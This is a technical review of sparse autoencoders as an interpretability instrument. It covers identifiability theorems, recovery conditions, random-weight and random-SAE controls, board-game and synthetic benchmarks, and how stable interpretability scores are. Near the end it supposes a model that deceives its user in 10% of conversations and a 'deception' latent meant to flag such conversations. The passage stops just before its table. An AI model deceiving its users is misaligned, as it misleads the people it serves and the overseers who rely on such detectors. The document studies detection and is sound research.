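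(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The reconstruction is then nearly as long as the code. Any 2k directions in the dictionary are perpendicular if δ is 0, and a nonzero code can produce the zero vector if δ is 1. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) takes the property from 2005 work by Emmanuel Candès and others.

Let both reconstructions lie within a distance ε of x. They then lie within 2ε of each other, so ‖D(z − z′)‖ ≤ 2ε. Each code has at most k active latents, so z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries and the property applies to it: √(1 − δ)‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖D(z − z′)‖. Combining the two inequalities gives

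‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

The bound limits how far apart two codes from one dictionary can be. If the model's features lie along the directions in D, with at most k present at a time, then one of the two codes can be the true one, and the bound limits the measurement error.

To see how tight it is, take the TopK SAEs with k = 40 that Nelson and colleagues trained on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. They scaled every activation to length 1, and the average squared error was 0.166, so a typical ε is √0.166 ≈ 0.407. With an assumed δ of 0.2, the bound is

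2 × 0.407 / √0.8 ≈ 0.91

The code has a length of about 1, so the bound excludes almost nothing of interest. It rules out two codes of length 1 with no latents in common, because they would be 1.41 apart. But an unrelated latent could still replace one that makes up 40% of the code's squared length. If all 40 coefficients were equal, 16 of the 40 latents could be different.

A useful guarantee would need a much smaller error. If a code of length 1 has 40 equal coefficients, each is 0.16. Guaranteeing that a latent with this coefficient is active in both codes would require a squared error below 0.005, about a thirtieth of the measured value.

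The assumed δ is also optimistic. Nobody can check the property directly, because a dictionary of 4,096 latents has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible sets of 80. But if two latents have a cosine similarity of c, δ must be at least c. In the earlier absorption example, the "Python" direction includes the "code" direction, which gives them a similarity of 0.71. One such pair raises the bound from 0.91 to 1.5.

### Codes from two different dictionaries

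The basic bound assumes that both codes use the same dictionary, but each training run produces its own. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data must give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. Their definition doesn't require a true set of features, so researchers can test whether an SAE meets it by retraining.

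Their first theorem is negative. It states that some dictionaries leave the code undetermined even if every run learns exactly the same dictionary. The proof puts four directions in one plane, for example

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.89, 0.45), d₄ = (0.45, 0.89)

The point (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂ and also 0.75d₃ + 0.75d₄. Both codes use two latents and have no error, but they share no latents. Any encoder that uses one pair could therefore use the other and be just as accurate, so a stable dictionary isn't enough in general to determine which latents are active. Trained SAEs may not have such dictionaries, though, since the one in the proof has all its directions in a k-dimensional subspace.

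The second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree:

- The restricted isometry property holds at some level δ below 1, but only for sets of latents that two actual codes use between them. Nelson and colleagues call this the approximate restricted isometry property.
- The reconstruction error is at most ε on every activation, and ε is small.
- For each latent, some pair of codes has that latent in common and no other.
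- Codes that use the same set of latents vary enough in their coefficients. A number ζ measures this variety.
- No activation is longer than some limit B.

Under these conditions, there is a reordering Π of the second SAE's latents, with some signs possibly flipped, for which

‖z − Πz′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k · ρ · (B + ε)/(1 − δ)

where ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k · ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)), and α depends only on δ. The first term is the basic bound. The second covers the difference between the dictionaries, since each direction in one lies within 2ρ of its partner in the other. Both terms go to zero as ε does.

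The theorem doesn't apply to real SAEs because their errors are too large. With k = 40 and δ = 0.2, it requires ε ≤ 0.005ζ, where ζ is the smallest singular value of a matrix whose columns are k codes. Since ζ can't exceed the length of the shortest code, which is about 1, the squared error would have to be below roughly 0.00003 on every activation. The measured average is 5,000 times larger. If one ignores the condition and inserts the measured error with ζ = 1, the bound allows the two dictionaries' directions to be up to 36 apart, although two vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. Setting ζ = 1 is also very optimistic, because the lower bound on ζ that the proof guarantees is less than 10⁻³¹ for k = 40.

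The condition on shared latents also conflicts with hierarchical features. If "Python" never occurs without "code" and each has its own latent, any two inputs that activate the Python latent also activate the code latent. An SAE with the correct latents then fails the condition, while one with absorption can satisfy it.

After the conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues rewrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it. Lean now confirms the explicit bounds, but the step from the assumptions about probabilities to the conditions Lean starts from still relies on a written argument.

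On real SAEs, Nelson and colleagues measured only how nearly the isometry property holds on average. They took sets of 80 latents and computed the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of each set's matrix of dot products. This was 0.183 for the TopK SAE and would be about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. The largest deviation is at least the root mean square, so for some sets δ is at least √0.183 ≈ 0.43, which raises the basic bound to at least 1.08.

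### Lower error, less stable codes

Nelson and colleagues also tried to build SAEs that come closer to meeting their conditions. AbsTopK keeps the k scores largest in absolute value, so coefficients can be negative and one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. Their "identifiable SAE" (iSAE) adds a training penalty on overlap between latents likely to be active together. The last variant also replaces the simple encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. They trained each variant from several seeds, matched the latents, and measured the overlap between two seeds' codes as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either.

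| Variant (Pythia-160M) | Squared error | Eigenvalue deviation | Overlap of active latents | Distance between codes | Similarity of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
| iSAE, five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.797 |

Distance is relative to the average length of a code. The variant with the lowest error has less stable codes than AbsTopK on every measure. An overlap of 0.375 means two runs share about 22 of their 40 active latents, while 0.631 means about 31. The table shows that a lower reconstruction error can't be used as a substitute for measuring agreement between runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its conditions don't hold here.

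When the researchers generated activations from 4,096 random directions, the five-step encoder worked as the theory predicts, with its error falling to 0.001 and the overlap between runs rising to 0.997. Real activations differ from this artificial data in some way that affects the results. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution or that the SAEs were too small.

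A further test suggests that the dictionaries themselves are part of the problem. The researchers replaced the trained encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, a search method that builds each code by adding the best remaining latent one at a time. For AbsTopK, the overlap between runs fell from 0.631 to 0.398. If the dictionaries determined the codes well, this more careful search should have produced at least as much overlap as the simple encoders did.

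### When the code matches the true features

Two runs can agree without either recovering the features that produced the activations. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied when an SAE does recover them. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of feature directions, that features occur independently and equally often, and that directions which share a dimension form opposite pairs or regular polygons. Their SAE has no constant vectors or sparsity penalty, uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder, and has at least as many latents as there are features.

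Under these assumptions, the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction loss, but the code can still be wrong. In one of their examples, feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0, −1), with values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), because B and C mostly cancel, and the code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The reconstruction is exact, but A looks like the strongest feature when it is the weakest, and C appears inactive.

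Cui and colleagues also derived how far the reconstruction error differs from the error in the code. Let W be the matrix of true directions and r the true feature values minus the code. When the dictionary equals W,

‖Wr‖² − ‖r‖² = rᵀ(WᵀW − I)r

The first term on the left is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the squared error in the code. In the example, r is (0, 0.8, 0.8), so the reconstruction error is 0, the code error is 1.28 and the difference is −1.28. A theory of the sparse autoencoder as an instrument would need this formula to convert between the two errors, but nobody can evaluate it for a language model, because doing so requires the true directions and the true feature values.

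The positive result is that the SAE recovers all features exactly in the limit where features become extremely rare, because almost every activation then contains at most one feature and features cannot cancel each other. This solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight in the loss to activation entries that mix many features.

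Tang and colleagues quantify "extremely rare". Their analysis replaces the true loss with a simpler one that considers each feature separately. If an activation contains m features on average, the two losses differ by at most Cm², where C is the largest squared error on any activation. At m = 0.1, this bound is 1% of C. The theorem requires m to be at most 1, and at that limit the bound equals C, which makes it uninformative. Nobody knows m for a language model, but good SAEs use tens or hundreds of latents per token, which suggests that m is far above 1.

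The theorems give sufficient conditions, so recovery can still succeed outside this range. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,000 known features, of which about ten were present at a time, ten times as many as their theorem allows. TopK SAEs still recovered 85% of the features with a cosine similarity above 0.95, while ReLU SAEs recovered none. Little theory covers the range between the theorems' conditions and real activations. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) bounds a reconstruction loss over a wider range of sparsity, but for a toy network that compresses known features instead of recovering unknown ones.

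### Places where training can stop

Training may not reach the best solution, even if that solution is correct. Tang and colleagues show that, as long as the same features keep activating the same latents, their simplified loss is convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, and vice versa. A loss with this structure can have partial minima, where changing the encoder or decoder alone doesn't lower the loss even though better solutions exist.

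Their smallest example has two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. The first latent responds to both features and has the decoder direction (0.5, 0.5). The second never activates. Both features are reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), so the squared error is 0.5 for each. One latent for each feature would give zero error, but training doesn't reach that solution because the second latent receives no gradient and no small change to the first reduces the error.

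Under the general theorem, every division of the features among latents that an encoder can produce has a corresponding partial minimum with positive loss, provided at least one latent responds to several features. The theorem doesn't bound the size of that loss or how often training ends there. Tang and colleagues offer indirect evidence from Llama 3.1 8B that training can end at a partial minimum. Restarting inactive latents during training led to a lower final loss, as expected if the restarts freed the SAE from a partial minimum, although having more active latents would also reduce the loss in other ways.

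At these points the SAE has a visible error. Their condition for zero loss implies that an SAE can also have no error and the wrong latents. The simplified loss is zero exactly when the SAE reproduces each feature's direction whenever that feature occurs alone. With more latents than features, many solutions meet this condition, which is how their SAEs could reach almost zero loss without matching any true direction.

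### One direction, infinitely many dictionaries

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the simplest case in which zero error leaves the dictionary undetermined. Suppose a signal always lies along one direction v and only its strength s varies. An SAE could use a single latent along v. It could also use two, with u any unit direction perpendicular to v and φ any angle below 90 degrees:

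d₁ = v cos φ + u sin φ, d₂ = v cos φ − u sin φ

Two latents with decoder directions v cos φ + u sin φ and v cos φ − u sin φ, where u is a unit vector orthogonal to the unit vector v, can reconstruct sv exactly. If each has a coefficient of s/(2 cos φ), the u parts cancel and the sum is sv. Every choice of u and φ gives another dictionary with no error, and TopK training does not favor any of them as long as k is at least 2. An L1 penalty favors latents that both point along v, because the coefficients sum to s/cos φ, which is smallest when φ is 0.

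The only assumption is that the signal is isolated, and real activations only approximate this, even where the first principal component (PC1) holds most of the variance. To check whether different seeds split PC1 differently, the paper ranked latents by how much the prediction loss rose when each was set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Adding a small L1 penalty raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error and the number of active latents changed by less than 1%.

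The result also complicates the use of interventions as evidence, because removing a latent can have a large effect by breaking a cancellation inside the SAE. A researcher could mistake that effect for evidence that the model relies on a feature. With φ = 60 degrees, both coefficients equal s. Setting one latent to zero removes half of the signal along v, but it also leaves the other latent's 0.87s along u uncancelled. In four models, removing only the parts of these top latents outside PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latents.

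These latents make up only about 1% of the dictionary. Removing PC1 before training made most of the top latents reproducible, but the share of all latents that matched between seeds stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the disagreement has other causes.

### A certificate for the spliced model

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, take a different approach. Their theorem assumes nothing about features or dictionaries. It needs only a frozen model, a frozen SAE and N test texts drawn independently from the same source. With probability at least 1 − q,

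R(M) ≤ R̂(h) + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/q)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/q)/2N)

The terms are as follows:

- R(M) is the original model's average loss per token on new text from that source, in bits.
- R̂(h) is the measured loss with the SAE spliced in, using only latents that were active on a separate calibration sample.
- ε̂ is the average absolute difference between the original and spliced losses on a text.
- η̂ is the share of test texts that need a latent outside the calibration sample, and Δ is the largest difference possible between two losses. The loss has such a limit because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's probabilities with a uniform guess.
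- The last two terms allow for sampling error and shrink as N grows.

For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 texts and q = 0.05, the right-hand side is 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.75 ≈ 7.92 bits. The certificate is much more practical than the other theorems because its assumptions are easy to meet and the researchers measured every term on real SAEs.

The theorem bounds the original model's loss, which is less useful because one can measure that loss without an SAE. Measuring it directly on the same texts gives a bound of 5.50 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and say the theorem is meant to test the SAE. If the bound holds up after passing through the reconstruction, the SAE has kept enough information about the model's predictions.

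"Enough" means the bound is lower than the loss of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for this model. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits. The next table gives the bound for unlimited test data at four layers and how often the spliced and original models have the same top prediction.

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Spliced loss (bits) | Bound (bits) | Beats a uniform guess | Same top prediction |
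|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 26.29 | No | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 17.05 | No | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 12.52 | Yes | 36.2% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 7.17 | Yes | 67.0% |

The SAE at layer 20 passes even though it changes the top prediction on almost two thirds of tokens. The spliced loss already includes the increase caused by the SAE, and ε̂ adds about the same amount again, so the bound is roughly the original loss plus twice the increase. An SAE with enough test data therefore passes if it raises the loss by less than about (16.97 − 5.29)/2 ≈ 5.8 bits. An increase of 5.8 bits makes the correct token nearly 60 times less likely on average.

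Failing the test is more informative than passing it. No amount of test data could certify the SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16. This may be partly because the test kept the 64 largest coefficients regardless of the selection rule an SAE used in training. The pattern also did not hold in GPT-2, whose layers differed little.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal exclude the meaning of latents from the certificate's scope. In the absorption example, the SAE that misses all Python code reconstructs every activation exactly, so it would get the same certificate as the SAE with correct latents. A stricter threshold than a uniform guess would make the certificate a better test of reconstruction, but the two SAEs would still get the same certificate.

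### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how a model works to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers. Such a bound can always be proved by running the model on every possible input, but four numbers between 0 and 63 give about 17 million inputs, and the count grows exponentially with the length of the input. An explanation can shorten the proof by covering many inputs in one step.

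The proof has to account for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation implies that the correct answer's logit is at least 5 above every other, and the unexplained part of the weights can change that gap by at most 3. The model is then provably right on all the inputs that the explanation covers. If the unexplained part could change the gap by 6, the proof would not show that the model is right on any of those inputs, even if it gets them all right. An error node in a circuit diagram instead restores whatever the latents miss.

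An explanation's quality can be measured by the length of the proof built from it and the tightness of the bound the proof gives. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations more faithful to the model gave tighter bounds. The assumptions need no separate check, because the proof is about the model's actual weights.

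The main obstacle was error with no apparent structure. When an explanation treats part of the weights as noise, the proof has to assume that the noise does as much harm as its size permits, and these worst cases add up over successive steps of the computation. Treating SAE error this way would make the bound loose, because a proof that uses only the error's length has to allow for the worst possible direction at every layer.

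## Can controls and known-answer tests replace a theory?

Chemists can rely on an instrument without deriving its errors. They test it on a blank, which contains none of the substance they are looking for, and calibrate it against standards of known content. SAE researchers use language models with random weights and SAEs with random parts as blanks. For standards, they use board games, artificial activations and labelled text, which play the same role as the metal grids in Hacking's argument about microscopes.

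### Language models with random weights

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it should find no learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. In one version they redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another they kept the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and redrew everything else. They also used the Pythia models from before the first training step.

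They scored the latents by "fuzzing", in which a language model reads a description of a latent and judges whether the marked tokens in a text activate it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Explained variance was often similar. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

The latents from the randomised models were simple but real. One in layer 12 activated on the word "small", and one in layer 24 on the word "tasks". A random network does not erase the identity of its input tokens. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

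Wx = (WD)z

which is a sparse sum with the same coefficients and different directions. An SAE could in principle recover z from either. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

A randomised model is therefore an imperfect control, because its activations still carry the structure of the text. Heap and colleagues made a better one by giving each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred, and the fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the score detects whether a latent follows a recognisable pattern in the text, but it does not show that the model learned the pattern.

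Token entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens, did separate trained from randomised models. It is 0 bits for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports a second difference, in the geometry of the dictionaries. It compares SAEs for ten layers of the small model SmolLM2-135M with SAEs that EleutherAI trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy. In all ten layers, a geometric measure stayed close to its floor for the random copy and rose above it for the trained model, but this evidence comes from only one pair of models.

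### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- Random decoder: the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
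- Near-random decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value.
- Random encoder: the encoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best latent for a labelled property, such as the sentiment of a review. In the causal editing test, researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

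| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Near-random decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The near-random decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

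The conclusion is sound, but the baselines do not match the trained SAE as closely as it may seem. The paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. Guessing also scores 0.5 on concept detection, so the random decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance and the random encoder 62%. The causal editing score averages two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, scoring about 0.5, which is not far below the random decoder's 0.554. In layer 19, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.512, so its near-tie with the baselines there is not very informative.

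The near-random decoder is both the most serious challenge and the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of its latents can reach a given feature direction is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. But a latent can be useful without reaching that direction. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of 0.6 along a feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction would typically have a component of only about 0.02.

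Both decoder baselines also have a fully trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active. Interpretability scores depend only on when latents are active, so they can be high even if the decoder directions are nearly arbitrary. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. A good label is therefore weak evidence about the direction a latent adds to the reconstruction. This matters to anyone using that direction to change the model's behaviour.

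Of the three measures, reconstruction best separated the trained SAEs from the baselines. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAE scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on concept detection in 21 and on causal editing in 20. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is poor evidence that two SAEs perform equally well. Reconstruction error can thus show that training improved the dictionary, but not that the latents are correct.

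Trained SAEs can also beat random dictionaries on practical tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE codes to match corresponding entries in different collections, such as two biomedical vocabularies. On the biomedical tasks, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than a random dictionary with the same width, sparsity and weighting of rare latents. The random dictionary did worse than the original activations.

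### Board games

A blank can expose a bad measure, but measuring how much an SAE misses requires a model whose features are known. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small GPT models that predict moves in chess and Othello, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. The models' input lists only the moves, but earlier work had shown that such models represent the board internally. A good SAE should therefore recover facts like "there is a knight on f3" as features. Chess has 768 such facts, one for each combination of piece and square, and Othello has 128.

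They used two scores, both based on F1, which combines precision (how often the fact is true when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the fact is true). Coverage is the F1 of the best latent for each fact, averaged over all facts. Board reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be recovered from all the latents that are at least 95% precise for some fact. The table gives the best result for each method, from more than 500 SAEs per game.

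| Method | Chess coverage | Chess board | Othello coverage | Othello board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The linear probes show that almost all of the information is in the activations. The SAEs preserved most of it but rarely represented a fact with a single latent. A latent that is always right but active in only a third of the relevant positions has an F1 of 0.5, which is about the average here. Several such latents can cover a fact together, which explains why the board scores are so much higher. Someone who watched only the best latent for "knight on f3" could miss many of the positions where it is true.

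The random-model control worked far better here than in Pythia. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are sparse in the input, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. Another reason is that words appear directly in the text, whereas a network has to compute the board from the moves in the transcript, which a random network does not do. Randomised controls are therefore most informative for properties that cannot be read off individual tokens.

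Karvonen and colleagues also found that doubling the width to 8,192 latents improved both board-game scores but hardly changed loss recovered at a given L0. They warn that researchers chose the list of facts and that the method may not carry over to other domains.

### Planted features

Researchers who generate artificial activations can know every true feature in them. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 features present in each. They gave the SAEs the correct width and L0, which nobody can do for a language model.

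When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of 3,200, counting a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity was above 0.8, while explaining about 67% of the variance. The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four types of SAE now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

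Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur only when a more general feature does, some tend to occur together, and about 34 are present at a time. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a language model also has more features than any SAE has latents. Matryoshka SAEs, the best type, reached an average F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the features that their latents matched, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained with the true labels.

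Reconstruction was again a poor guide to the quality of the latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, explained the most variance but had poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained even more variance but recovered the features less well. Their stronger encoder lowered the error by using accidental overlaps between directions.

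It is unclear how far these numbers apply to language models. TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% when only how common the features were changed, and nobody knows how common features are in a language model. The two tests also differ in how many features are active relative to the number of dimensions. The test with 3,200 features has one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while *SynthSAEBench* has one for every 23. If Gemma 2 2B has 160 active features on a typical token, it has one for every 14. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how to match a real model's number of features, feature correlations or feature hierarchy.

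The benchmark is intended as a minimum standard, since an SAE that fails when every feature really is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. That is reasonable for a type of SAE that fails under many settings, but a single failure is weaker evidence because artificial data can be harder than real activations in some respects. The benchmark reproduces several patterns known from language models, including the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs and a trade-off between precision and recall as L0 changes, so it may be a fair guide to which SAE is better. It cannot be used to determine the miss rate for a particular latent in a particular model.

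### Tests on labelled concepts

*SAEBench*, from Karvonen and colleagues, includes several tests that use real activations and text with human labels, such as a person's profession or the language of a passage. These labels provide known answers for a few concepts rather than every feature. Researchers still have to check that a high score means a good SAE.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran versions of three kinds of test on *SynthSAEBench*, where the true quality of each SAE is known. Concept detection did reasonably well. Across 35 SAEs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with the similarity between learned and true directions, for features that the SAEs had room to represent. But when the classifier could use 16 latents, scores on single features could not identify the best SAEs. Almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although average similarity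 to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Two other tests failed. Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained only on male doctors and female nurses, then sets the gender latents to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions and values, and this test ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64. Targeted probe perturbation removes latents for one concept and checks that classifiers for related concepts still work. At its usual setting, its scores had almost no correlation with SAE quality. On Gemma 2 2B, scores on both tests fell during training when they removed 500 latents.

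Some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs came from these two kinds of test and is now weaker. The SAEs' low absorption rates and results on planted features do not depend on those tests.

The tests are also noisy. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the test's random seed. Targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents scored 0.094 on average, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. For concept detection on a larger set of 113 datasets, a difference of less than 0.01 was enough. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

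Checking a benchmark against artificial data again raises the question of whether the data is realistic. When Chanin varied the artificial model within reasonable limits, the correlation between spurious correlation removal scores and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Causal editing and automated interpretability can't be checked this way because artificial features have no meaning that can be described in words.

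### How stable are interpretability scores?

Automated interpretability is the most common evidence that latents are meaningful, so its measurement error matters. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one choice at a time: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the language model that writes the description, or the wording of the description. The study covered four scoring methods, and SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

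These choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, for every method and both models. In the method where a language model predicts the activity on each token, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in Pythia-160M, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11%, in a case where the text collection accounted for 50%. If a paper scores a new SAE with its own procedure and compares the result with published scores, any difference may therefore come from the procedure rather than the SAE.

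Scores for individual latents were especially unstable. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, so it would be 1 if each latent's score never changed. For detection, the most stable method overall, it was 0.18 in Pythia-160M and 0.07 in Apertus-8B when only the draw of examples changed. For three of the four methods, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the latents hardly differ in quality, but either way the score is a poor basis for choosing latents.

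This doesn't show up in averages, since the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different text collections. Comparisons of averages over many latents, such as those between trained and random models, are therefore safer than rankings of single latents. Merely rewording a description also changed its fuzzing scores so much that the intraclass correlation was only 0.24 to 0.27.

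Van der Ben and colleagues note that some variation between text collections may be genuine, since a latent for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia. They tested only whether the scores are repeatable, and a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Zhang and Wang add that a randomly drawn test set may contain no text that activates a rare latent, in which case it cannot test the latent's description.

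### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general way to handle such problems. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which tested many regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that appeared to respond to human emotions. Research on SAEs can produce false discoveries in the same way. If someone tests 74,000 latents that are unrelated to deception, at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about 3,700 to appear linked to it by chance.

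The proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate of an unknown quantity. Researchers would state a statistical model of what they are estimating, test the finding against specific alternatives, and report its uncertainty. The simplest alternative is that training made no difference, which they can test by repeating the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights.

Suppose the best latent in a trained model separates lies from honest answers with 80% accuracy, and the best latents in 19 randomised copies reach between 60% and 75%. If training made no difference, the trained model would come first out of 20 only 5% of the time. The trained model's lead over the copies, at least 5 points, is also a fairer measure of the finding than its 30-point lead over guessing. Méloux and colleagues found that a test of this kind removed some false discoveries made by probes and greatly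 reduced other effects.

They call this a very low bar. Passing it would show that the latent depends on training, but the latent might still track the topic of the lies instead of their dishonesty. Checking for that requires a separate test, for instance with lies and honest answers on the same topics.

Stating the uncertainty is harder. Researchers can measure how much the result varies by repeating the analysis with new texts and with SAEs trained from different seeds. Neither test detects an error that every SAE shares, such as failing to represent a rare kind of lie. To include that error, researchers need a model of how features produce codes, which a theory of the apparatus would provide. The statistical approach still needs such a theory, but it makes the assumptions explicit.

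Méloux and colleagues think the underlying problem is identifiability, because several incompatible explanations often fit the same observations. They propose that researchers judge an explanation by how well it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions, including ones they did not use to find it. Researchers can already run this test on a single claim, such as whether removing a latent changes a model's answers to a certain kind of question, and report an error rate. The rate would hold only for the kinds of question and intervention they sampled.

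## Which published conclusions does the error put at risk?

How much reconstruction error weakens a finding depends on what the finding claims, so an SAE that leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained does not make every finding a fifth less reliable.

| Claim | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|
| A latent tracks a concept | The latent misses cases, or its label is inaccurate |
| A concept is absent | The concept is in the error, or another latent has absorbed it |
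| A list of causes is complete | Some causes are in the error |
| One cause is larger than another | Part of the smaller cause is in the error or in other latents |
| Changing a latent changes behaviour | The effect is real, but the latent's direction mixes several features |

### Absence, completeness and rank

Suppose a model deceives its user in 10% of conversations, and a "deception" latent activates in 0.1% of the honest ones. The next table shows the probability that a conversation is deceptive after checking the latent, for three hypothetical detection rates.

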